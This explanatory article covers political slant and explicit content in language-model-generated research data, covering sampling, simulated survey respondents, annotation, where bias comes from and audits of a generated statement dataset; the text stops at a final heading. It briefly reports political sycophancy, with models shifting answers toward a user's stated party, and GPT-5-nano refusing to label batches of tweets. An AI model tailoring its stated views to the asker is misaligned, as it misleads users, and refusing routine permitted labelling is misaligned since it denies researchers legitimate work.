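# Political bias and explicit content in research data generated by language models

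## How language models are used to produce data on political views

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. In the 2020s, social scientists began using them to produce research data on political views. The models write political statements for experiments, answer survey questions in place of people, and sort existing texts by topic or position. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Political-LLM* that publications on language models and political science grew by more than 300% between 2020 and 2024. These models' data can lean to one political side, misrepresent how opinions are distributed, or contain hateful, violent or sexual text. Some of these faults are obvious in the output, but others show up only when researchers compare it with data from real people.

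### How a model produces text

The researcher starts with a prompt, a passage of text for the model to continue or answer. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It stops when it reaches a length limit or a stop sequence, a string of characters the researcher chose to mark the end.

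Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose the prompt reads "Asked about abortion, the voter replied that it should be", and the model gives "legal" a probability of 60%, "illegal" 30% and "restricted" 10%. Over 1,000 runs, about 600 answers will be "legal". A setting called temperature, $T$, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At $T = 0$ the software always picks the most likely token, so all 1,000 answers are "legal". *A Survey on GPT-3* (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022) describes these controls as they appeared to users of that model.

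Researchers who use a language model to label texts usually set the temperature at or near zero, so that the same text gets the same label on a second run. That setting can ruin an opinion estimate if the split among repeated answers is supposed to represent the split among voters, because at a temperature of zero the model repeats its most likely answer and the minority answers disappear.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made this way of working practical. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was given new tasks only through written prompts. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the few-shot setting, it also contained worked examples, typically 10 to 100. Neither setting changed the parameters. A GPT-3-style model here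 means any language model that continues or answers a written prompt without training for the particular task.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a survey question, a base model may answer it or write five more survey questions, since both are plausible ways for a document to continue. Researchers therefore make the prompt look like the start of the document they want. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, wrote the prompt as an interview, put the participant's party or income into an earlier exchange, and had base models write the next reply.

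An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The model first learns from answers written by people. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then generates answers and learns to favour those that score well, with a penalty at each token for diverging too far from the model as it was at the start of this step. Preference tuning is the part of this training that rewards the answers raters prefer. Raters can include models as well as people. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4's training used classifiers based on GPT-4 to check answers against written rules.

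Preference tuning matters for political data mainly because it changes the probabilities of a model's answers. A base model's probabilities come from the text it learned from, while an instruction-tuned model's also reflect its raters' preferences, and the range of answers can narrow. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three open models before and after this further training, using 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. When each generated reply counted as one participant, the base versions came closer to the real distribution of opinion in all three pairs, but the tuned versions generally did better when the researchers asked directly for the percentages. A model can therefore estimate public opinion fairly accurately without reproducing it in simulated replies.

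### Three kinds of data

**Written statements and questions.** A typical prompt is:

> Write one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement about the minimum wage, similar in length and style.

Researchers can use language models to write political statements when existing data is scarce. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) needed many pairs of opposed statements on the same topic to test whether reward models score one side's opinions higher. Existing collections were small; the political compass test, a popular online quiz, has only a few statements. They therefore had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the pairs, fifty per request, until they had 13,855. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market.

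**Answers from simulated respondents.** A simulated respondent is a model answering survey questions under a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits:

> You are a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican. Should the federal government raise the minimum wage? Answer yes or no.

A set of simulated respondents is often called a silicon sample. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-3 simulates human subpopulations for social research* describes an early version that used thousands of backstories from real US survey participants. Researchers use silicon samples to save money, because interviews are expensive, especially for long questionnaires and small groups. According to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), they try to do this by testing draft questionnaires on models, adding simulated respondents to groups with too few real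 ones, and sometimes skipping the survey altogether. Some researchers don't use personas and instead ask the model what share of the population would choose each option.

**Labels on existing texts.** Annotation means giving each text a label, such as "opposes abortion" or "hate speech":

> Does the following post support abortion rights, oppose them, or take no position? Answer with one word.

Researchers use language models to label political text because the models are fast and cheap. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, obtained 963,151 labels from eight models for about $152. They saved much of the money by putting many posts into one prompt. Researchers still need people to produce gold labels, the human labels against which they check the model's. Pipal and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study in which two trained assistants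 had coded 3,962 tweets. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, advises political scientists to label 100 to 300 cases by hand before they trust a model with the rest.

### Slant, random error and explicit output

Slant is a systematic error that favours one political side, so generating more data does not reduce it. Generated statements may argue one side's case better, simulated respondents may support one party's policies too often, and a labelling model may mistake conservative posts for hate speech more often than liberal ones.

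Random error does shrink, and it is easy to confuse the two. Take a policy that exactly 50% of the public supports, and a model whose simulated respondents support it 58% of the time. With $n$ answers, the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary from one run to the next, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{n}}.$$

The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points at 1,000 answers and 0.16 at 100,000, so the 95% confidence interval narrows from about 55–61% to 57.7–58.3%. The estimate is still 8 points off, and neither interval contains the true value. The larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more precise. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a survey of real people, because every further generated answer comes from the same biased source.

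Bang and colleagues measure a model's accuracy in respondents. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of $r$ people picked at random. On an evenly split question, a random sample of about 39 people has a typical error of 8 points, because $\sqrt{0.25/39}$ is about 0.08. A model that usually missed by that much on such questions would therefore be worth 39 respondents, even if it generated 100,000 answers. On 250 questions from polls run in October and November 2026, the sixteen models in the study were worth between 7 and 49 respondents each.

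Systematic errors in model-generated survey data don't necessarily favour one political side. For example, if the simulated respondents agree with one another far more than real people do, the data can match the public's average opinion exactly but greatly understate how much opinions vary.

Explicit output is generated text that is hateful, threatening, violent or sexual. A reader can often recognise it in a single text, whereas slant usually shows only across many. Whether it counts as a fault depends on the project, because someone building a hate-speech detector may want examples of it, while someone writing survey questions does not. Li and colleagues warn at the start of their survey that it might contain offensive text from language models.

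### From prompt to analysis

Producing data on political views with a language model involves five stages: prompting, generation, automatic filtering, human review and analysis, though a project may skip one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses three broader stages: generation, curation and evaluation. Faults can enter at any stage, including filtering and review, which are meant to remove them.

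The topics, wording and order of options in a prompt can each skew the results. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026), simulated respondents from Chile, France and Brazil chose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the positions of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. When a model also writes the prompts, its tendencies affect both the prompts and the responses. In early trials for *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude produced mostly US-centric political test prompts.

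When a model generates text, its own political slant can enter the data, as can explicit content. Asking for balance does not guarantee it. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested models on writing news summaries with a requested political leaning, and those with openly available weights struggled to write right-leaning ones. A judge model (a language model that checks or scores text) rated most of the failed summaries as centrist. The judge may have misrated some of them, but a researcher who requested equal numbers from each side could easily end up with a weaker right-leaning half. Models also sometimes refuse requests, which leaves gaps in the data. Pipal and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano sometimes refused to label large batches of tweets, and they had to add an instruction to make it comply.

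The automatic filter then discards text that looks harmful or breaks the required format. It can miss explicit output and discard harmless text. If it discards more from one political side than from the other, it creates a slant that the generated data did not have. Format checks can also remove a lot of data. With one text per prompt, Hilbig found 95 unusable responses among 147,825. With ten texts per prompt, one model's responses were unusable for 72% of the items in one task, and the remaining 28% may not be typical.

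Human reviewers catch errors the filter missed, usually by reading a sample. Two of Fulay's team read random pairs from their collection and found that every statement they read took a political position appropriate to its side. They still could not rule out a systematic difference in style between the two sides, and reading alone probably could not have done so. A reader can easily spot a misfiled statement, but not a small average difference in persuasiveness between the sides across 13,855 pairs. Reviewers' own politics can also affect their judgments, which is a reason to have people with different views read the same texts.

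Researchers add further errors during analysis when they treat generated answers as human answers, or a model's labels as gold labels. The narrow confidence interval in the example above is one such error. Faults in the data can also carry over to another model trained on them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that training on generated text makes later output more typical and less varied. But according to earlier work reviewed in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), adding generated examples can help a classifier learn rare categories, though it may pass on the generating model's biases.

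### The models in use in 2026

The first studies used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is withdrawing, gives shutdown dates of 4 January 2024 for the GPT-3 models, and 28 September and 23 October 2026 for the remaining versions of GPT-3.5. In November 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for 14 January 2027, with GPT-6 models as the replacements. The early experiments still show how a fault can arise, but its size in a current model must be measured again.

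Researchers in 2026 mostly choose between commercial and open-weight instruction-tuned models. They reach commercial models, such as the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families, Claude and Google's Gemini, over the internet and pay by the amount of text. They can download open-weight models, such as Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small, and run them on their own machines. Hilbig's case for open-weight models is that researchers pay no charge per request, don't have to send restricted texts to a company, and can keep an exact version of the model. Capability is also less of an obstacle than it was. The best of five open-weight models that fit on a laptop matched or beat the best of four commercial models on nine of 34 political labelling tasks, and the average gap across all 34 was small.

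Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers do not release base versions of their most capable models. Researchers who want the wider spread of answers that base models give therefore have to use smaller ones, such as the base versions of Qwen3-14B or Olmo 3.

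## Where the political slant comes from

Political slant can enter a language model's output at four points: the text the model learns from, preference tuning, the developer's rules for contested topics, and the user's prompt. Most models that researchers tested up to mid-2026 lean left on US questions. The evidence suggests that this lean begins in the training text and often grows during tuning, but one sentence in the prompt can reverse it.

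### Training text

Training text that favours one side should make that side's arguments more probable in the model's output. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this on two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words). They further trained separate versions of each model on six text collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They then scored every version on the Political Compass, which uses 62 statements to produce a social and an economic score, each from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

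The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Its social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after news. Longer training on more partisan text did not push it to either extreme. The training text also affected other tasks, such as hate-speech detection. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 at detecting hate aimed at Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The right-leaning version did slightly better on hate aimed at white people, scoring 86.9 compared with 86.2.

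The Political Compass is a weak instrument, however. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that forced-choice quizzes give unstable answers. A model that has to pick an option often takes a different position from the one it takes when it writes freely, and rewording the question can change its choice. This is a serious problem for studies that used the quiz to place a single model, such as *More Human than Human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2024), which found that ChatGPT leaned left. That study asked each question 100 times, which averages out random variation but not the effect of the wording. Feng's main result is more reliable because every version of a model took the same quiz. A six-point shift is good evidence that the new text changed RoBERTa's answers, whatever RoBERTa's actual position. Shifts of less than a point could be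 noise.

Feng's experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but not that ordinary training text is lopsided. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for such an imbalance in the data behind the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the base models' training documents leaned left or right. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

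Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the documents with the models' positions on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. This fits the idea that models absorb the politics of their training text, but it is limited evidence. The comparison covers only eight issues, and the training collections are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match any of them. The causal evidence comes from experiments like Feng's.

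Commercial developers rarely disclose their training text, so researchers have to study its influence indirectly. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, did this by comparing the same model's answers in different languages. Most Polish text comes from Poland, where support for abortion is low, and most Swedish text comes from Sweden, where support is among the highest in the world. If training text shapes a model's views, the model should be more conservative about abortion in Polish than in Swedish. Walker and Timoneda had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" in Polish, Swedish and English, and "The independence of Catalonia will be" in Catalan and Spanish. They collected 500 completions for each combination of model and language, and two people labelled them.

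| Language | Completions counted | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Liberal on abortion | 109 | 161 |
| Swedish | Liberal on abortion | 147 | 213 |
| English | Liberal on abortion | 129 | 448 |
| Catalan | Against independence | 64 | 14 |
| Spanish | Against independence | 169 | 84 |

Both models were more liberal on abortion in Swedish than in Polish, and more hostile to Catalan independence in Spanish than in Catalan. The Polish completions more often contained judgments such as "murderer" and "a criminal", while the Swedish ones more often described a woman in control of her body. Walker and Timoneda also report probabilities from a statistical model, which are well above the raw shares. For GPT-3.5, the estimated probability of a liberal answer is 43% in Polish and 53% in Swedish, while the raw shares are 22% and 29%. Both measures put the languages in the same order. GPT-4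 also repeated itself often on Catalonia, with 357 repeated answers among its 500 Spanish completions, so these hold less information than 500 different ones would.

### Preference tuning

If the raters' preferences have a political lean, tuning can pass it on to the model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine base and tuned models with the US public, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

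Their measure takes the order of the options into account, so that "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". For two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over $N$ ordered options, the similarity on one question is

$$1 - \frac{W(D_1, D_2)}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance: the average number of steps by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the first of four options, while the public splits evenly between the first and second. Half the answers must move one step, so $W = 0.5$ and the similarity is $1 - 0.5/3$, or about 0.83. The scores below are averages over all the questions.

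| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs, base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21 Labs, tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

The answers from OpenAI's base model were about equally close to those of conservatives and liberals. The tuned model was further from everyone, and furthest from conservatives. It was further from everyone mainly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas even people in the same party disagree. For instance, it put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden. On religion, however, it was closer to conservatives.

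Tuning had a smaller effect on AI21's models. The tuned version stayed closest to moderates and moved only slightly towards liberals. Who rates the answers may explain part of the difference. Santurkar and colleagues note that the raters OpenAI has described publicly were mostly young and college-educated, like the groups its tuned models matched best. They could not confirm the link because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

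Comparisons between versions of commercial models are also hard to interpret because we don't know what else changed. OLMo 3 is more informative because its developer publishes the data from each stage of training. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions, though less clearly. The example answers used in the first stage of tuning contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the preference data contained 4.5. In this one model family, tuning seems to have strengthened an existing lean. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean even in models trained to prefer true statements, so this can happen without partisan raters.

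### The developer's content rules

Developers also decide how their models should handle contested topics, and build these rules into training or apply them to the finished answers. Walker and Timoneda call both methods filtering, and argue that it can add its own bias. OpenAI filtered GPT-4 much more heavily than the version of GPT-3.5 they used, and focused on English. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, liberal completions on abortion in their results rose by 52 in Polish, 66 in Swedish and 319 in English. The increase was largest in the language that received the most filtering, as we would expect if their argument is right.

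Walker and Timoneda go too far in attributing the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filtering, because GPT-4 was also a larger model with newer training data. Their labelling experiment further complicates the argument, because GPT-4 chose left-leaning labels less often than GPT-3.5. Both models placed 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, translated into Polish and Swedish, on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. On economic tweets, the estimated probability of a left-leaning label fell from 59% with GPT-3.5 to 41% with GPT-4 in Polish, and from 80% to 69% in Swedish. Walker and Timoneda suggest that the filters push answers towards liberal positions only on sensitive topics such as abortion. For researchers, this means that a model's political slant when writing is a poor guide to its slant when labelling.

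A developer's country can also affect a model's slant. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had eight models write about 212 political issues and found the models strikingly similar on almost every issue. The two largest disagreements were about Chinese politics. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was often neutral about internet restrictions in China and mostly positive about the country's political system, while models from US developers tended to be negative about both. Content rules and differences in training text could explain these disagreements equally well.

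A rule can have political effects without mentioning politics. All the models wrote in favour of same-sex marriage, and Röttger and colleagues point out that a general instruction to "encourage fairness and kindness", from OpenAI's published guidelines, could be enough to produce that.

### The user's prompt

A model may also change its answer to suit the person asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines this tendency, called sycophancy, as aligning with views that the user states or implies. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) measured its effect on political tests by giving six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats'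 answers on 70–77% of the questions.

They then added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to 14–43%, so all six models sided with Republicans more often than with Democrats. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. Claiming to be a university researcher made almost no difference.

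Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified asker as left-leaning. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear 75% of the time. But the models may have been attributing their own preferred answers to the asker. The two shifts also differ in size partly because a model that starts at 75% has far more room to fall than to rise. The main result does not depend on the explanation. A score from one plain prompt describes how a model answers an anonymous questioner, and can badly mispredict how it will answer someone else.

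Users can also ask for a position directly. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for texts for and against a given position on each of 212 issues. It usually complied on 167 issues when asked for texts in favour and on 197 when asked for texts against, though it often included the other side's arguments. The more strongly it favoured one side by default, the harder it was to get purely one-sided text for the other.

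### How far recent models lean

Newer tests try to avoid the weaknesses of short quizzes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote for or against real motions: 2,701 from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing ones such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Rewording the instructions changed some votes, mainly those of smaller models, but not the overall pattern. When Chen and colleagues placed the models on the same scales as the Dutch parties, however, they scored centre-left on economics but well to the right of the progressive parties on social questions.

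Agreement with a party can be misleading, because a model that tends to answer "for" will look close to any party that supports most motions. A second test by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by attributing the same motion to different parties and counting how often the model's vote changes. Naming a right-wing party reduced support in most models, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. However, the models in the study were small or already old, and the best known were GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

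*IssueBench* replaces forced choices with writing tasks. Röttger and colleagues took 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots and combined them with their 212 issues. They tested the models on 1,000 of the templates and sampled five answers per prompt. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took the same position in at least half of its own texts, even though the prompts didn't ask for one. On 20 issues, they could compare the texts with the views of US voters who answered an online questionnaire. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of these issues and more extreme than the voters of either party on ten. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while the models consistently wrote against it. The voters were volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole. But the objection to forced-choice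 quizzes doesn't apply here, because the left lean appears in free writing across 1,000 different wordings.

The most recent of these tests used human judges. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected questions on 20 contested US issues, mostly adapted from Reddit posts, and had five models answer them. They also had GPT 5.4 write answers that gave each side one short paragraph. Then 7,434 Americans stated their position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

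| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, by 0.06 to 0.12. Grok was balanced on average, but only because it leaned left on some issues, such as abortion, and right on others, such as deportation. On school vouchers and the protection of hate speech, most models pleased conservatives more. Since the prompts came from people on both sides, the left lean is unlikely to be only a reaction to survey-style questions from an apparent academic. The newest models in the study date from early 2026 and do not include the GPT-6 family.

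Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Its test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the faults the grader looks for: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering a personal opinion, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts drew the most bias, and The Decoder reported that strongly liberal ones drew more than strongly conservative ones. Stray and colleagues likewise found lower approval for answers to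 charged prompts. But OpenAI's scale does not distinguish left from right, so the 30% reduction does not show how far the models' lean has changed.

Anthropic tests whether a model treats matched requests from opposing sides equally well. The result depends partly on which model grades the answers. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers to 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two models' grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked.

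### What counts as neutral

These tests use different standards for a model without slant. It would score zero on the Political Compass, match the spread of public opinion on Santurkar's measure, or sit midway between the parties in the comparison with US voters. OpenAI wants it to express no opinion, and Anthropic wants it to help both sides equally. These standards can conflict. If 80% of the public supports a policy, a model that matches public opinion should support it in 80% of its answers, but one that gives each side equal space should split its text evenly.

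Stray and colleagues propose instead that an answer should win as much approval as possible from both sides, in equal measure. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The two-paragraph answer won on 60% of the issues. Grok's answers had a small average gap, but the first step eliminated them on 95% of the issues. Some raters also objected to the goal of equal approval. One criticized the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue did not have two sides.

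Whether some findings count as bias depends on the standard used. GPT-4 often left Catalonia's future to a vote of the Catalan people, which Walker and Timoneda count as a pro-independence bias but someone else might call neutral. The general left lean depends less on the standard. It appears when researchers compare models with public opinion, party voters, parliamentary votes, and the approval of each side, although Grok is an exception on the last of these. The size of the lean cannot be compared across tests, because each has its own scale and zero point.

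The purpose of research data usually determines which standard to apply. Simulated respondents should match public opinion, even where it strongly favors one side. Paired statements for an experiment should be equally persuasive, regardless of how many people agree with each. Labels should be equally accurate for texts from both sides.

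## Slant and wording in generated political statements

A pair of opposed political statements is a fair test only if the statements differ in little besides their position. If the left-leaning statement also gives a better reason or sounds friendlier, a reader who prefers it may be responding to the writing rather than the politics. A wording artefact is a difference in phrasing that accompanies one side throughout a collection but is not part of that side's position. TwinViews-13k is a good place to look for such artefacts. Fulay and colleagues generated its 13,855 pairs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, published the prompt, sample pairs and audit results, and then used the pairs to measure political bias in other models.

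### How GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs

Fulay and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-3.5 a prompt requesting 50 "statement pairs that are left-leaning and right-leaning in nature". The prompt included a template with three fields (left statement, right statement and topic) and an instruction to return nothing else. It named no topics, so these came from GPT-3.5, which often repeated the same ones, such as climate change, gun control, immigration, labour unions and taxes. The researchers see a benefit in this repetition, because when the same view appears in many phrasings, no single phrasing has much influence. This evens out accidental differences in wording, but not a tendency to phrase one side's views more attractively.

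According to the paper's main text, the researchers instructed the model to keep the statements as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt printed in the appendix has no such instruction. They may have used a different version of the prompt or printed an incomplete one, but anyone who reuses the data can't safely assume that the matching was part of the design.

The left and right statements are fairly even in length, at least in the nine pairs printed as samples, where the left ones average about 14 words and the right ones 13. The two statements on business regulation match almost word for word, and each has ten words and gives a reason. The left one is "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment", and the right one is a call to reduce them "to promote innovation and economic growth".

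Statements of equal length can still differ in whether they give a reason. Both statements on public transport have fourteen words, but only the left one gives a reason, saying that transport should be affordable "to reduce traffic congestion and air pollution". The right one says only that investment "should be minimized" and that people should rely on private vehicles. On abortion, the right statement gives a reason by describing abortion as taking a human life, while the left one asserts a woman's right to choose without defending it. Nine pairs are too few to tell which side has the better arguments across the whole collection.

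### The audit

Two of the researchers read pairs of statements and found none misplaced, but the paper does not give the number of pairs they read. Without it, readers cannot tell how common an error they could have missed. The team then used two judge models, Gemma-2B-instruct on every statement and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on 300 random pairs. Each judge had to answer "liberal" or "conservative", and the researchers recorded the probability of each word.

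| Judge | Statements | Intended side: mean, median | Other side: mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Left | 0.814, 0.873 | 0.116, 0.046 |
| Gemma | Right | 0.645, 0.768 | 0.298, 0.166 |
| GPT-3.5 | Left | 0.896, 0.902 | Available for only 4 statements |
| GPT-3.5 | Right | 0.811, 0.827 | Available for only 6 statements |

Gemma usually labelled both left and right statements as intended, but its mean probability for the intended label was 17 percentage points lower for right statements. The medians differ by only about 10 points, so part of the gap in means comes from a minority of right statements that Gemma scored as ambiguous or liberal.

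GPT-3.5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction, but its averages are too favourable because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the most likely words. A right statement, for example, dropped out of the average if "conservative" was not among those words. The averages omit eight right statements and five left ones for this reason, and an audit should catch such cases.

### Unclear statements or a biased judge

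The gap between Gemma's results for left and right statements could come from the statements themselves or from a bias in Gemma's judgement. Going by the medians, Gemma favoured the intended label by about 19 to 1 for left statements and 4.6 to 1 for right ones. Suppose the statements were equally clear on both sides, and an even-handed judge would give odds of 9.4 to 1 for each. A judge that doubled the odds of "liberal" would then give 18.8 to 1 on the left and 4.7 to 1 on the right, almost exactly matching Gemma. But an even-handed judge would produce the same numbers if the right statements were less recognisably conservative, so the audit figures cannot separate the two explanations.

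Fulay and colleagues examined the statements that Gemma rated least likely to belong to their intended side. Only a few were clearly out of place. More often, the view fit the intended side but the style belonged to the other. In their example, a right-leaning statement calls for parents to be free to pick early childhood education that suits "their values and preferences". School choice is a conservative cause, but the wording is more typical of the left, which seems to have affected Gemma's rating.

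Other research gives some support to each explanation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a comparison in which generated text resembled the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republicans. If GPT-3.5 has the same tendency, its conservative statements may sound somewhat liberal. Judges can also be biased, as in a study cited in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), where GPT-4 leaned slightly left, compared with people, when it classified the politics of news sources.

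Whether the school-choice wording is a fault depends on how the data is used. A test of whether a model prefers left-wing positions works better when both sides use the same vocabulary, because then only the positions differ. But a classifier trained to recognise conservative speech would be learning from atypical examples. For either purpose, it is a problem if only one side borrows the other's language.

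### When the judge resembles the writer

The GPT-3.5 check has a further weakness, because a version of GPT-3.5 also wrote the statements. Both versions probably portray conservatives in much the same way. If that portrayal is a caricature, one version will generate it and the other will score it highly. A high score therefore shows that the statements match GPT-3.5's portrayal of each side. Real conservatives might not recognise themselves in it, and the study had no human subjects who could have checked.

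Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, found that language models judge the political slant of their own text differently from that of other models' text. They had nine models write new articles from summaries of 2,100 news articles by human journalists, producing 56,700 in all. Five of the models then acted as judges, labelling articles as left, centre or right. Each judge's labels showed a bias in the generated articles as a whole, and a stronger bias in the same direction in its own articles. Llama 2-Chat, for instance, placed every model's articles further to the right than the other judges did, and its own furthest of all.

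GPT-3.5 and an instruction-tuned Gemma stayed relatively close to the judges' average. That is mildly reassuring about the TwinViews audit, which used models from the same two families, but the versions differed and a news article gives a judge much more information than one sentence. The judges were also not very accurate, and GPT-3.5 labelled only 56.2% of articles correctly on a test set with known answers.

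To reduce the effect of a judge's bias, Trhlik and Stenetorp had it score the human article as well, and subtracted:

$$\text{shift} = \text{score of generated article} - \text{score of human article}.$$

If a judge places everything too far left by the same amount, the error affects both scores equally and cancels. The same method would help with TwinViews. If Gemma were also less sure about statements by real conservatives than about statements by real liberals, the gap would probably be due to Gemma. The correction is incomplete if a judge treats generated text differently from human text, and the results for the judges' own articles suggest this can happen.

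A simpler control is to include some text whose politics are known. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations of many models, and its labels for all the chat models were mostly left-leaning. The comparison included two models built to lean left and right, and the labels for both mostly matched their intended leanings. GPT-4o mini could evidently recognise right-leaning recommendations, although it may still have had a smaller bias in ambiguous cases.

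Trhlik and Stenetorp asked every model for a left-wing, a right-wing and an unlabelled version of each article. The left-wing request reliably moved the tuned models' articles to the left, but the right-wing request brought most of them only to the centre. This imbalance may be smaller in TwinViews, because GPT-3.5 wrote both statements of a pair in the same answer and could contrast them.

### What the reward models preferred

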